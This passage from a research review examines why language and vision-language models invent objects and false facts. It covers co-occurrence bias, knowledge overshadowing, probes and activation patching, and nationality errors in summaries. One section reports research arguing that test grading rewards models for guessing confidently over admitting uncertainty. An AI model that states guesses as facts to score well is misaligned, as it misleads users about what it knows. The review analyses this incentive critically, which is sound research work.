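| InternVL3-9B | 19.1% | 31.2% | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 12.0% | 18.0% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| Emu3-Chat | 32.8% | 51.3% | 2.7% | 18.8% |
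| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 4.5% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 47.0% |

The missed objects are the more persuasive half of this evidence, because resemblance doesn't explain why a model would miss a train when it is in an office. Unexpected objects might be missed just because they are smaller, so the researchers compared them with objects of similar size in POPE. The models found fewer of the ORIC objects in every size group. GPT-4o, for example, found 94.9% of the large objects in POPE and 87.4% of those in ORIC.

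The invented objects are harder to interpret because CLIP favors objects that match a picture's visual features, so it may have selected objects that resemble something in the picture as well as objects expected there. The result for Grounding DINO supports this concern. This object detector matches words to regions of an image and doesn't write sentences, yet its rate of invention rose the most. Either the expected objects look like something in the photographs, or a vision system can learn associations itself. Neither explanation depends on patterns learned by a decoder that writes sentences.

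### The laptop behind the black patch

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a cruder edit and made a stronger claim. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, they argue that models invent more objects in images they saw during training, and that the fault is mostly in the last step of the model. Their benchmark, POPEv2, has 500 photographs from the MSCOCO training set, which developers commonly use to train vision-language models. A second copy of each photograph has a black rectangle over one object, and the model has to say whether that object is there.

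When the object was covered, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered yes 51% of the time. The rate was about 35% for the InternVL2 models. In the Qwen2-VL family, it rose with model size, from 6% at 2 billion parameters to 22% at 7 billion and 36% at 72 billion.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes. One photograph shows a woman and a girl in front of a laptop. When a black rectangle covers the laptop, a person might well guess what is underneath, or take the rectangle for a dark screen. Larger models may simply be better at this kind of inference. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that annotators may distinguish "absent" from "not visible", and a black patch makes an object not visible.

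The evidence about images seen in training is limited. An appendix to the study repeats the test on photographs from the MSCOCO validation set, which the model had not seen, and reports a higher score. The comparison covers only LLaVA-1.5 and appears as a chart without numbers. Even if the difference is real, it may reflect memory of particular photographs, and remembering that one picture contains a laptop is a different mistake from having learned that desks usually have laptops on them. A more informative comparison in the appendix shows that LLaVA-1.5 invented many objects when it described photographs whose training captions contained almost no invented objects, so it wasn't copying errors from those captions.

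To locate the fault, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to predict whether a photograph contained a dog. They tested both the probes and the model on 177 photographs in which a black patch covered the dog. A probe on the last layer's image features made 9 errors (94.92% accuracy), while the model itself made 34 (80.79%). The researchers conclude that the model retains the information almost to the end, but that the output layer, which turns the final activations into a logit for each word, fails to use it.

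This argument has a gap. The probe averages the activations from many positions in the input, but the output layer receives only those from the last position, so the model could have lost the information before it reached the output layer. The probe also had thousands of photographs to learn about dogs alone, and a classifier's ability to extract something from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

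The researchers' second piece of evidence is a method called Obliviate, which retrains only the output layer, about 2% of the model. They had the model caption images from its own training data and collected the phrases that introduced invented objects, such as ", and a dining table". They then minimized a combined loss:

loss = −log P(correct text) + α · log P(phrases with invented objects)

The first term keeps the model's normal abilities, and the second makes the invented phrases less likely. The setting α controls how strongly the training suppresses them.

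Li, Zhou and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on questions about covered objects rose from 49.0% to 84.2%. On a separate test, the share of its captions with an invented object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%. However, the other published figures imply that the model recognized only 82% of the visible objects, down from 95.4%. It correctly said no for 176 more images and correctly said yes for 67 fewer. This is a net improvement, but much of it comes from the model being more likely to say no.

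The best argument that the bias originates in the output layer is Obliviate's comparison on LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Retraining only that layer raised the combined score on POPEv2 from 81.9 to 83.4, while retraining the whole model lowered it to 80.4. This shows that the output layer is a convenient place to intervene, but not that the bias originates there. If earlier layers favor "dining table" too strongly, lowering that word's logit at the output will still help.

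### Weak vision and look-alikes

The main alternative explanation is that a poor image encoder leaves gaps and the language prior only fills them. If so, better vision should remove most of the errors. Results from POPEv2 offer some support for this. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 gave wrong "yes" answers almost as often as the 7B version (49% versus 51%), while LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which processes images at higher resolution, brought the rate down to 34%.

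In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) make the strongest case that weak vision explains the errors. They asked three models 10,791 questions about properties that objects did not have, such as whether a jacket was leather, and repeated the questions with a blank gray image. If the prior caused the errors, a model's preference for yes with the gray image should predict them. A classifier using that preference was right at most 59.0% of the time, barely better than the 57.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. For "rubber", "paper" and "leather", the models did not lean toward yes with the gray image, but they wrongly answered yes in 26 to 44% of cases with real pictures.

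This is good evidence against a prior that depends only on the words of the question. It is weaker evidence about invented sinks, because a gray image also removes the kitchen, and with it any association that starts from something in the picture. Errors about properties may also be a separate problem. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that an internal intervention against invented objects also reduced errors about relations between objects in three of five models, but had little effect on errors about properties.

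Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, argue that vision is mostly good enough. They selected expected but absent objects by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

This score compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would do so by chance, so an object doesn't score high just for being common. Qwen2-VL-7B recognized 92.5% of the present objects and correctly rejected 97.9% of the random absent ones, but only 86.8% of the expected absent ones. Across the models and both sets of objects, accuracy on expected absent objects was 8.4 to 38.4 points below the average for present and random absent objects. Leading questions caused more errors. When the wording implied that an absent object was present, as in "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", Qwen2-VL-7B pointed out that there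 was no such object only 59.3% of the time.

As with POPE, however, confusion between similar objects may account for part of the gap, since hair or a helmet can look like a cap. Confusion and association may even be the same fault. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) describes a model that reports a sink when shown a toilet, apparently because it mistakes part of the toilet for one. Its explanation is that toilets and sinks often appear in the same training images, so the model learned to connect some of the toilet's features with the word "sink". If this is right, co-occurrence caused the error by changing what the model perceives, so the error can't be attributed to vision or association alone.

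### Long answers and rewarded guesses

Invented objects tend to come late in a description, so errors may build up as the text gets longer, though length alone cannot explain which objects a model invents. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, using three older models and 500 photographs. They cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made the inventions appear earlier in the answer. The researchers think the model runs out of things it can recognize and continues with things that would plausibly be there.

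They also gave each model five different prompts for the same photograph, and only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one answer. Random errors would repeat much less often, so this result fits association well.

Training that rewards guessing is a more fundamental explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some errors are unavoidable after initial training, even on perfectly accurate text. They imagine using a language model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, by checking whether the model gives a statement more than a certain probability. They prove that

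error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is tiny, and δ should be small after initial training. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore often state wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

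Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers the average score. Developers who optimize for such tests will therefore get models that guess.

The same incentive applies to images. Suppose a model sees a photograph of one corner of a kitchen and is asked whether the kitchen has a sink. If 80% of such kitchens have one, answering yes earns 0.8 points on average, while saying that the sink might be out of view earns none. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since association determines the guess and the grading rewards guessing. The incentive may explain why a model states a weak association confidently, but not why it says "sink" rather than "bathtub". It also doesn't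 explain inventions well when the kitchen is in plain view, because the model could earn the full point by looking. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday and got three different wrong dates, whereas most of the invented objects in the five-prompt experiment recurred.

Readiness to guess and mistakes about objects that tend to appear together seem to be largely separate weaknesses. If guessing were the main cause of these mistakes, models that admit uncertainty should make fewer of them. CoSimUE, the benchmark by He and colleagues, includes 100 questions that the picture cannot answer, such as the city where someone took the photograph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed the most uncertainty on these, scoring 70.0 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 38.6. But on paired questions about objects that tend to appear together, GPT-5 was right 71.0% of the time and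 Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 58.9%, the lowest of the six recent models. These object questions required a yes or no, however, so the ability to express doubt could not help.

### How much does each cause explain?

DO-Bench and CoSimUE both try to separate the causes, with limited success. Each scene in DO-Bench lacks a typical object and contains an out-of-place one. Wang and colleagues measure perception by cropping the picture around the out-of-place object and counting how often the model recognizes it. They measure resistance to the prior by averaging the errors on both objects over all versions of the question, from the neutral one to the most misleading.

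| Model | Perception score | Prior resistance score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |

The two InternVL models recognize the cropped object about equally well but differ greatly on the other score, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. However, the "prior" here is mostly the misleading statement in the prompt and only partly what the model learned about kitchens. Since the score averages error levels rather than changes in them, a model that would have invented the object without the misleading statement also gets a low score.

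CoSimUE compares co-occurrence with similarity more directly. GPT-5 suggested objects likely to appear in each of 500 photographs, and an image generator used these suggestions to edit the photographs. For the similarity pairs, the generator made small random changes instead. A model has to answer correctly for both the original and the edited image.

The published percentages are consistent with 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs. By those counts, GPT-5 failed on 98 co-occurrence pairs (29%) and 42 similarity pairs (24%), a difference small enough to be chance. The six recent models had failure rates 2.4 to 8.9 points higher on the co-occurrence pairs. Confusion between similar objects therefore seems to cause nearly as many failures, though the co-occurrence pairs may also just be harder. The paper describes the added objects both as likely to co-occur and as "contextually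 inappropriate", so it is unclear what the co-occurrence pairs test.

He and colleagues also conclude that better language models mainly reduce co-occurrence errors and that better image encoders mainly reduce similarity errors. Some of the differences behind this conclusion are very small, and the same improvements reduced both kinds of error. A higher-resolution encoder improved LLaVA-1.5-7B by 1.2 points on co-occurrence and 3.1 on similarity, or about four and five pairs respectively. The move to LLaVA-1.6, with higher resolution and better training data, improved the two scores by 26 and 24 points.

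A newer test suggests that recent open models still have difficulty when an expected object is missing. For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one of a familiar pair of objects from real photographs, such as the wheels under a skateboard. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 48.0% of the questions about the erased objects, compared with 69.3% of the questions about counting many similar objects. Many of the questions about erased objects were deliberately misleading, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of association either.

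The best estimate comes from combining Causal-HalBench with ORIC, since both tested GPT-4o. In Causal-HalBench, replacing a single companion object removed about a sixth of GPT-4o's wrong yes answers about expected objects. This is probably near the low end of association's share, because the rest of the scene stayed the same. In ORIC, GPT-4o's error rate for expected objects was about twice that for random ones, so expectation and resemblance together account for at most about half of those errors. Association alone would then explain between a sixth and a half of the errors, although the two studies used different questions. For InternVL3-9B, the same calculation from ORIC gives an upper limit of nearly 90%, so the share depends on the model. These figures don't carry over directly to captions.

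## How does an association become a word in the report?

When an editor replaces the oven in a photograph with a surfboard, some models stop reporting a nonexistent sink. So the oven contributed to the word "sink", but the experiment doesn't show how. Most research on how this happens uses text-only models, because researchers can change their input one word at a time and, for a few open models, search the training data.

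### Adding up the cues

One explanation treats hallucination as a competition between associations. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, define a trigger as any selection of words (or pieces of words) that appear in the input in a particular order, even if other words come between them. They measure the association between a trigger and an output as

Ψ(output, trigger) = log [P(output, given the trigger) ÷ P(output)]

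A score of zero means that the trigger makes no difference, and a positive score means that it makes the output more likely. This is pointwise mutual information again, the measure that Khayatan and colleagues used to choose expected objects, but here it applies to groups of words of any size. If the triggers are independent of one another, their scores add up:

log P(output, given the input) = log P(output) + sum of Ψ over all triggers in the input

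Like the formula in ACT-R, this one adds a baseline and a contribution from each cue. A false continuation beats the true one when its total is higher. If the two continuations are about equally common overall, their baselines cancel out and only the associations matter. Sun and colleagues think a single strong trigger often decides the result.

The paper's main example comes from Olmo-7B, an open language model. The text describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits the description, but the model continued with Elton John, who is English. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John even more likely because the words "Lion King" are associated with him. He wrote songs for the film, but whether a singer has seen it doesn't help identify him.

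The kitchen caption works the same way if the photograph counts as one more trigger, which goes beyond what the study tested. Suppose the caption so far reads "A kitchen with a stove and a", and the photograph shows a window but no sink. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Cue | Effect on "sink" | Effect on "window" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any cue | 1% | 1% |
| The word "kitchen" | × 8 | × 2 |
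| The word "stove" | × 4 | × 1 |
| The photograph | × 0.5 | × 5 |
| Resulting probability | 16% | 10% |

Each association score is the logarithm of a multiplier, so adding the scores multiplies their effects. The total is 2.08 + 1.39 − 0.69 = 2.77 for "sink" and 0.69 + 0 + 1.61 = 2.30 for "window". The photograph raises the odds of "window" over "sink" by a factor of 10, but the two words raise the odds of "sink" over "window" by a factor of 16. Without "stove", the probability of "sink" would drop to 4% and "window" would be more likely. The words a model has already written can therefore determine the next one, so one invented object can lead to another.

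The independence assumption fails in this example. Most kitchens have stoves, so "stove" adds little evidence once the caption contains "kitchen", and adding both scores in full counts much of the same evidence twice. If "oven" and "refrigerator" also each multiplied the probability of "sink" by 4, it would reach 256%. The formula also counts "kitchen", "stove" and the pair "kitchen … stove" as three triggers, although any text that contains the pair must contain both words. Sun and colleagues present this part of their work as an intuition, not a rigorous proof.

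Another part of the paper avoids impossible probabilities by adding up logits. It considers the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and proves that one can represent each trigger by a separate direction in its activations, almost at right angles to the others. The logit of a word can then be a weighted sum:

logit of a word = sum of (weight of each trigger × its association with the word)

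The softmax turns these logits into probabilities that total 100%. The proof shows only that such a network is possible, and training may produce a different one. Kitchens and stoves can still be correlated in the training data even if the network represents them with directions at right angles.

For a simplified network, Sun and colleagues also derive a limit on how much training can change an association. It is proportional to

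frequency of the trigger × |model's average prediction − true frequency of the output|

A common trigger therefore produces strong corrections until the model's predictions match the data, while a rare trigger has little effect even if the predictions are very wrong. This would explain why a model learns that kitchens have sinks long before it learns the exceptions.

### Finding the trigger

To find the trigger behind a particular error, Sun and colleagues make 512 variants of the prompt. They replace randomly chosen words with others that the model represents similarly, so "born" might become "married" or "died". They run the model on all the variants and score each word by how much more often the false detail appears when that word is present. They keep the 20 best candidates, add one more word to each, score the results and repeat.

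In one case, GPT-4o had to summarize a scientific paper from its web address alone. It described a different paper, a famous one on an optimization method called Adam. The search traced the error to fragments of the address. When the researchers kept those fragments and replaced the rest of the prompt with nonsense, or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper.

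The researchers ran a larger test on false outputs from seven kinds of task, including invented software packages, biographies and scientific references. They kept the half of each prompt that a method had identified as responsible, filled in the rest in four ways, and counted how often the same false detail came back. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it came back 46.5% of the time when their own method chose the half, compared with 19.8% for the best competing method. With Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

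The comparison somewhat favors the new method because it searches for words that work across many contexts, which is what the test measures, while the competing methods try to explain one output in one context. The results for Llama varied from 18.7% for questions with false premises to 86.8% for a set of numerical questions, on which even the weakest competing method reached 54.4%. Some wrong numbers may be common answers. The test measures how often the output follows the trigger but doesn't divide by how often the output occurs anyway, so a common answer can get a high score without any association.

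Olmo's developers published its training data, so the researchers could check the associations against about 400 million documents. For each pair of trigger and false detail, they calculated what share of the documents containing the trigger also contained the detail. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error in the model.

This is stronger evidence about training than most image studies provide, since those usually estimate co-occurrence from MSCOCO labels rather than from all of the model's training data. But like the hit ratios for captions, it doesn't account for details that are common everywhere, which will appear in many of the documents and many of the model's answers whatever the trigger is. Dividing both measures by the detail's overall frequency would show how much of the correlation comes from association.

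### How true facts become false answers

A model that learns only true statements can still combine them into false ones. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the cause knowledge overshadowing, which happens when a common pattern makes the model overlook the part of a prompt that calls for a different answer.

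The same team's later paper illustrates it with greetings. "Happy New" leads to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". If the first is much more common in training, the model may ignore "Groundhog", respond to "Happy" alone and produce "Year". More generally, when the same words appear with one detail in many training examples and with another in only a few, the error is to give the answer that fits the common detail when the prompt contains the rare one. A model that reports a parrot when the pirate has an eagle on his shoulder may be making the same mistake with an image.

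Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors in Olmo-7B. When they asked the model for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. The model also named Albert Einstein when they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity.

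They then trained several models on made-up facts, so that they could control how often each kind appeared. Their measure is a relative error rate:

R = share of rare prompts that get the popular answer ÷ share of popular prompts that get it

For example, if the model gives the popular answer to 80% of the popular prompts and wrongly gives it to 40% of the rare ones, R is 40/80, or 50%. On questions about the dates of events, R for Llama-2-7B was 45.7% when popular examples outnumbered rare ones 10 to 1, and 70.5% when the ratio was 100 to 1.

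Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this pattern into a formula. They report that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

- Relative popularity: the number of popular examples divided by the number of rare ones.
- Relative length: the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the detail that distinguishes it.
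- Model size: the number of parameters.

For popularity, the formula is

R = α log(P ÷ P₀)

where P is the relative popularity and α and P₀ are constants. The other two have the same form with different constants. An increase from 5:1 to 50:1 should therefore add as many percentage points as one from 10:1 to 100:1. To illustrate relative length, the paper uses the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", to which a model answered "Kim Jong Un". The paper counts one word piece for "singer" and six for the rest, so the relative length is 7.

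The researchers fitted the law using models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on sequences of random word pieces. Popularity ranged from 2:1 to 100:1 and relative length from 1:1 to 100:1. The training sets had at most about 20 million word pieces, compared with about 3 trillion for Olmo-7B. The researchers then used the law to predict error rates for models fine-tuned (trained further) on made-up facts in ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%.

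This is a good result for popularity and length within the tested range, but the line must flatten somewhere. In the 2024 experiments with random word pieces, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100:1. R also varies greatly with the kind of question. At the same 10:1 ratio, R for Llama-2-7B was 45.7% on questions about dates but 72.7% on questions containing "not".

The evidence on model size is the weakest. In the 2024 experiments, the average R in the Pythia family of models was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.4% at 1 billion and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. At a ratio of 100:1, the largest Pythia model had a lower R than the smallest (92.7% against 95.8%). Comparisons between families show larger differences, but those models differ in more than size. The law also assumes that the training data stay the same, whereas developers usually give larger models more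 data and further training. The law therefore doesn't predict that GPT-5.2 will invent more objects than LLaVA-1.5-7B, and on DO-Bench GPT-5.2 invented far fewer.

For large models, Zhang and colleagues offer only individual examples, since they could not examine or vary the training data. They told GPT-4o that the cat in Schrödinger's box was already dead and asked for the chance of finding it alive. GPT-4o answered 0% when the question was short, but 50%, as in the original thought experiment, when they listed the contents of the box at length. This fits the predicted effect of length, but two prompts can't establish it.

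Another experiment shows that the model has not entirely lost the hidden detail. The researchers ran each prompt twice, with and without the word that the model seemed to be ignoring, and subtracted the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities:

new score = log P(word, given the full prompt) − log P(word, given the prompt without the detail)

The subtraction removes what the model would predict from the rest of the prompt alone, much as Ren and colleagues subtracted a model's predictions without the image. On questions about dates, the share of correct answers from Llama-2-7B rose from 41.4% to 65.0%. So in many cases the detail had shifted the probabilities toward the correct answer, but too weakly to change the model's answer. About a third of the answers were still wrong, either because the correction was too crude or because the detail had too little effect to recover.

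Both papers suggest that overshadowing is a side effect of generalization, the ability to apply a learned pattern to new cases. In the 2024 experiments, stronger weight decay, a standard technique for improving generalization, produced more overshadowing errors. Their mathematical argument is less convincing because it shows only that an upper limit on errors about popular facts falls as those facts become more common. This doesn't imply that the model will apply those facts to rare cases.

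### The same route for true and false facts

Researchers study what happens between the prompt and the answer by altering a model's activations and measuring how the output changes. In one influential account, a model recalls a fact in three steps. Early layers gather what the model has learned about the name in the prompt. Attention in the middle layers then moves this information to the position where the next word will appear, and the upper layers pick out the property that the prompt asks for.

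False answers can arise in the same way. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with 12,293 prompts about facts, such as where someone was born. They suggest that because Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", the same association can produce both the statement that he studied there, which they treat as true, and the false statement that he was born there. Obama actually taught in Chicago and attended college and law school elsewhere, so the example also shows how easily a human reader can miss this kind of error.

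The researchers blocked the flow of attention from the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified a false answer as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. By this test, 1,406 of the 8,787 false answers from Llama-3-8B (16%) were associated. The true share could be higher, because the cutoff is strict enough that many correct answers must also fall below it. The test measures how much an answer depends on the name, and the study doesn't count how often the two appear together in the training data.

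They then corrupted the model's representation of the name and, separately, of the last word in the prompt. This changed the predictions for associated errors in much the same layers as for correct answers, but had much weaker effects on other errors. Cheang and colleagues describe this as independent support for their account, but it isn't fully independent, because an answer that depends on attention to the name will also depend on how the model represents the name. The similarity to correct recall across the layers is still informative, because the classification did not guarantee it.

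Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, rising from 1% of all answers for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 14% for those with the most. Guesses that hardly depended on the name fell from 94% to 34%. The model therefore made fewer errors overall about familiar subjects, but a larger share of those errors came from something it had learned about the subject.

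### When a familiar name prevents "I don't know"

These experiments don't explain why a model answers at all when it doesn't know the fact in question. It seems to do so partly because recognizing a name makes it more likely to answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that distinguish known names from unknown ones in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across athletes, films, songs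 and cities.

When the researchers activated the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model declined nearly every question, and they could even make it decline one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature made it decline far less often. Activating the "known" feature had a smaller effect on average, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

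The features also affected recall. The parts of the attention mechanism that retrieve facts about a name normally give more weight to names the model knows. Activating the "unknown" feature reduced this weight even for familiar names, and activating the "known" feature increased it. Recognition therefore influences both whether the model answers and how strongly the name's associations affect the answer.

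A related mechanism seems to exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Features that lead it to decline to answer are active by default in conversations with users, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. It apparently could not recall a specific paper of his, but his name had weakly activated the features for known names and answers. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline.

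In this case, familiarity explains why the model answered, and the association between Karpathy and deep learning explains the answer it gave. However, to get clear effects, researchers had to change the features much more than they normally vary. This was also true in Gemma 2, where the added signal was about twice as large as the activations. The mechanism is therefore real but probably only part of the explanation.

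Something similar may happen with images, though none of these experiments tested it. Recognizing a kitchen may make a model too ready to answer questions about what the kitchen contains.

### Restoring a damaged image, one part at a time

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* is the most detailed study of how invented objects arise inside these models. It tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 48 layers. Between them, the models use four ways of feeding the image into the language model.

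The researchers used 1,000 questions from the adversarial set of POPE and a technique called activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with enough random noise in the image features to reduce its accuracy to chance.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one component (the attention part or the other main part of a single layer) to its saved state.

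The effect of a component is the change that restoring it makes to the gap between the two possible answers:

effect = (correct logit − incorrect logit, after restoring) − (correct logit − incorrect logit, before restoring)

The study then compared these effects between questions the model had answered correctly and questions on which it had invented an object. Components with a larger effect on the correct answers form what the paper calls the visual grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on the invented answers form the hallucination pathway. Each model had between 6 and 30 hallucination components, mostly in the early layers and at either end of the network. The grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers.

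To test whether the hallucination components cause inventions, the researchers weakened those components' output. They chose the settings on 100 questions and tested them on 400 others. Inventions fell by 40% in LLaVA-1.6 and by as much as 76% in Llama 3.2 Vision, and no model lost more than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Weakening the same number of random components did not help and tended to cause slightly more inventions. Switching off the grounding components reduced accuracy to chance.

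The components clearly matter, but the small loss of accuracy means that the model also began to miss objects that are present. On yes/no questions, each invention avoided adds a correct answer, so accuracy should rise unless the model newly misses at least as many objects as it stops inventing. LLaVA's inventions fell from 5.0% to 3.0% with no reported loss of accuracy, so it may have just said no more often. Obliviate, the method that retrains only the output layer, had a similar side effect.

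The components may therefore carry a general tendency to say yes rather than the association between kitchens and sinks. Weakening them helped most on POPE's adversarial questions and least on the random ones, which would fit with their carrying associations. But the models already invented fewer objects on the random questions, so there was less to improve.

The paper also reports that 61 to 83% of the grounding components' effects favored the correct answer when the model was right, but only 21 to 33% did when it invented an object. The paper concludes that the visual evidence is still present in these cases, but that the components that normally carry it now support the false answer.

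The method could produce much of this reversal. When a model invents an object, the saved activations come from a run that ended in the wrong answer, so restoring them tends to bring that answer back. The researchers also selected the grounding components because their effects were higher on correct answers than on inventions. The result fits the paper's interpretation, but it would also appear if the components passed on whatever the model had perceived, including a dishwasher that it mistook for a sink.

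### What connects the text and image findings

Language models and vision-language models both seem to produce false details using many of the same components that produce correct ones. Llama-3-8B retrieves a wrong city through the same layers as a right one, and the grounding components of a vision-language model contribute to both its correct answers and its invented details. Developers are therefore unlikely to find a separate source of invented details that they can remove without side effects.

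The location of the bias is less certain. Retraining the output layer reduced invented details, but weakening components that are mostly much earlier in the model also did, so neither result shows where the association first enters.

No experiment covered here follows a single association from the training data to an invented object in a caption. Sun and colleagues connected errors to training documents, but only in text. The dual-pathway study looked inside vision-language models, but it used yes/no questions that already named the object and did not examine the training data. "Kitchen" may lead to "sink" in a caption by the same route that leads from "Obama" to "Chicago", but this is still only a reasonable conjecture.

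## How do associations put false facts into summaries?

Summaries are a good place to test for association because the source is text and often contains the right answer in plain words. If a model describes a French writer as Korean in a summary, it can't have made that mistake by misreading an image.

The summarization model BART was given an article about Jung Lee, "a well-known French writer" from Paris. Its summary began "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers." Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) suspected that the name caused the error. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, they tested this by changing names in thousands of other articles.

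### Changing only the name

Researchers took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people, each giving the person's name and nationality. They replaced the name with that of someone from another country and left everything else unchanged, including the nationality. For each pair of countries, they had a model summarize 400 altered paragraphs. They counted an error when the summary gave the nationality that went with the new name.

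One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a French sprinter and five-time national champion over 100 meters. When the researchers changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART generated the claim that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother." The paragraph didn't mention Tokyo or the man's parents. The mixed parentage may combine the nationality in the text with the one the name suggests, though a single example can't establish that.

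Only the name changed, so the name must have caused the error. This is clearer evidence than the edited photographs, because replacing an oven with a surfboard can also damage the rest of the picture.

BART gave the wrong nationality in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. The rate varied more between individual countries, from 0% for Tanzanian names to 66% for Vietnamese names in paragraphs about Japanese people. It also depended on the rest of the paragraph. French names caused the error in 5% of paragraphs about Americans but in 51% of paragraphs about Japanese people.

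All the new names belonged to real people with Wikipedia pages, such as the Japanese sprinter Tsukahara, so the errors might have come from what BART had memorized about them. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia and again found many more errors for Asian names than for European ones. They concluded that memorization was not the explanation.

Their detailed results suggest a more mixed answer. Averaged over all the countries, the error rate fell from about 12% to 4% for German names, from 18% to 3% for French names and from 33% to 19% for Japanese names, but it rose from 16% to 26% for Chinese names. Memory of particular people may explain most of the errors with European names, but it doesn't explain those with Chinese names. The rates for Vietnamese names are identical in the two tests for every country, so they probably come from the same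 names and add no new evidence.

The researchers also checked whether the errors followed associations that BART had learned in pre-training, its initial training on general text. They gave it incomplete sentences such as "[Name] is a citizen of" and looked at which country got the highest score. BART chose the right country for 71% of the Asian names, 55% of the European ones, 35% of the African ones and 14% of those from the Americas. The countries it guessed most accurately from names also tended to be the ones it most often inserted into summaries by mistake, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the two rankings.

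This resembles knowledge overshadowing, but Ladhak and colleagues did not examine the training data, so they could only suggest why the link is stronger for Asian names. The training text may stereotype Asian people, the names may be easier to recognize from their spelling, or the languages they come from may be more clearly tied to one country. The results for Tanzania fit the last suggestion, since Kenyans also speak Swahili. The results for Cuba fit it too, since Cuban names caused almost no errors, perhaps because people in many countries have Spanish names. Later experiments with synthetic surnames avoid this uncertainty because the researchers set the strength of the association in training.

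### Copying, rewriting and fine-tuning

The researchers compared BART with another summarization model, PEGASUS, and with two versions of BART in which training on summaries had changed fewer parameters. In one version, training changed only adapters, which are small components added to the original model. In the other, it changed only the last layer. All four models learned from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

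| Model | Average length of copied passages, in word pieces | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all parameters trained | 2.0 | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| BART, adapters | 1.7 | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| BART, last layer only | 4.7 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| PEGASUS | 8.5 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

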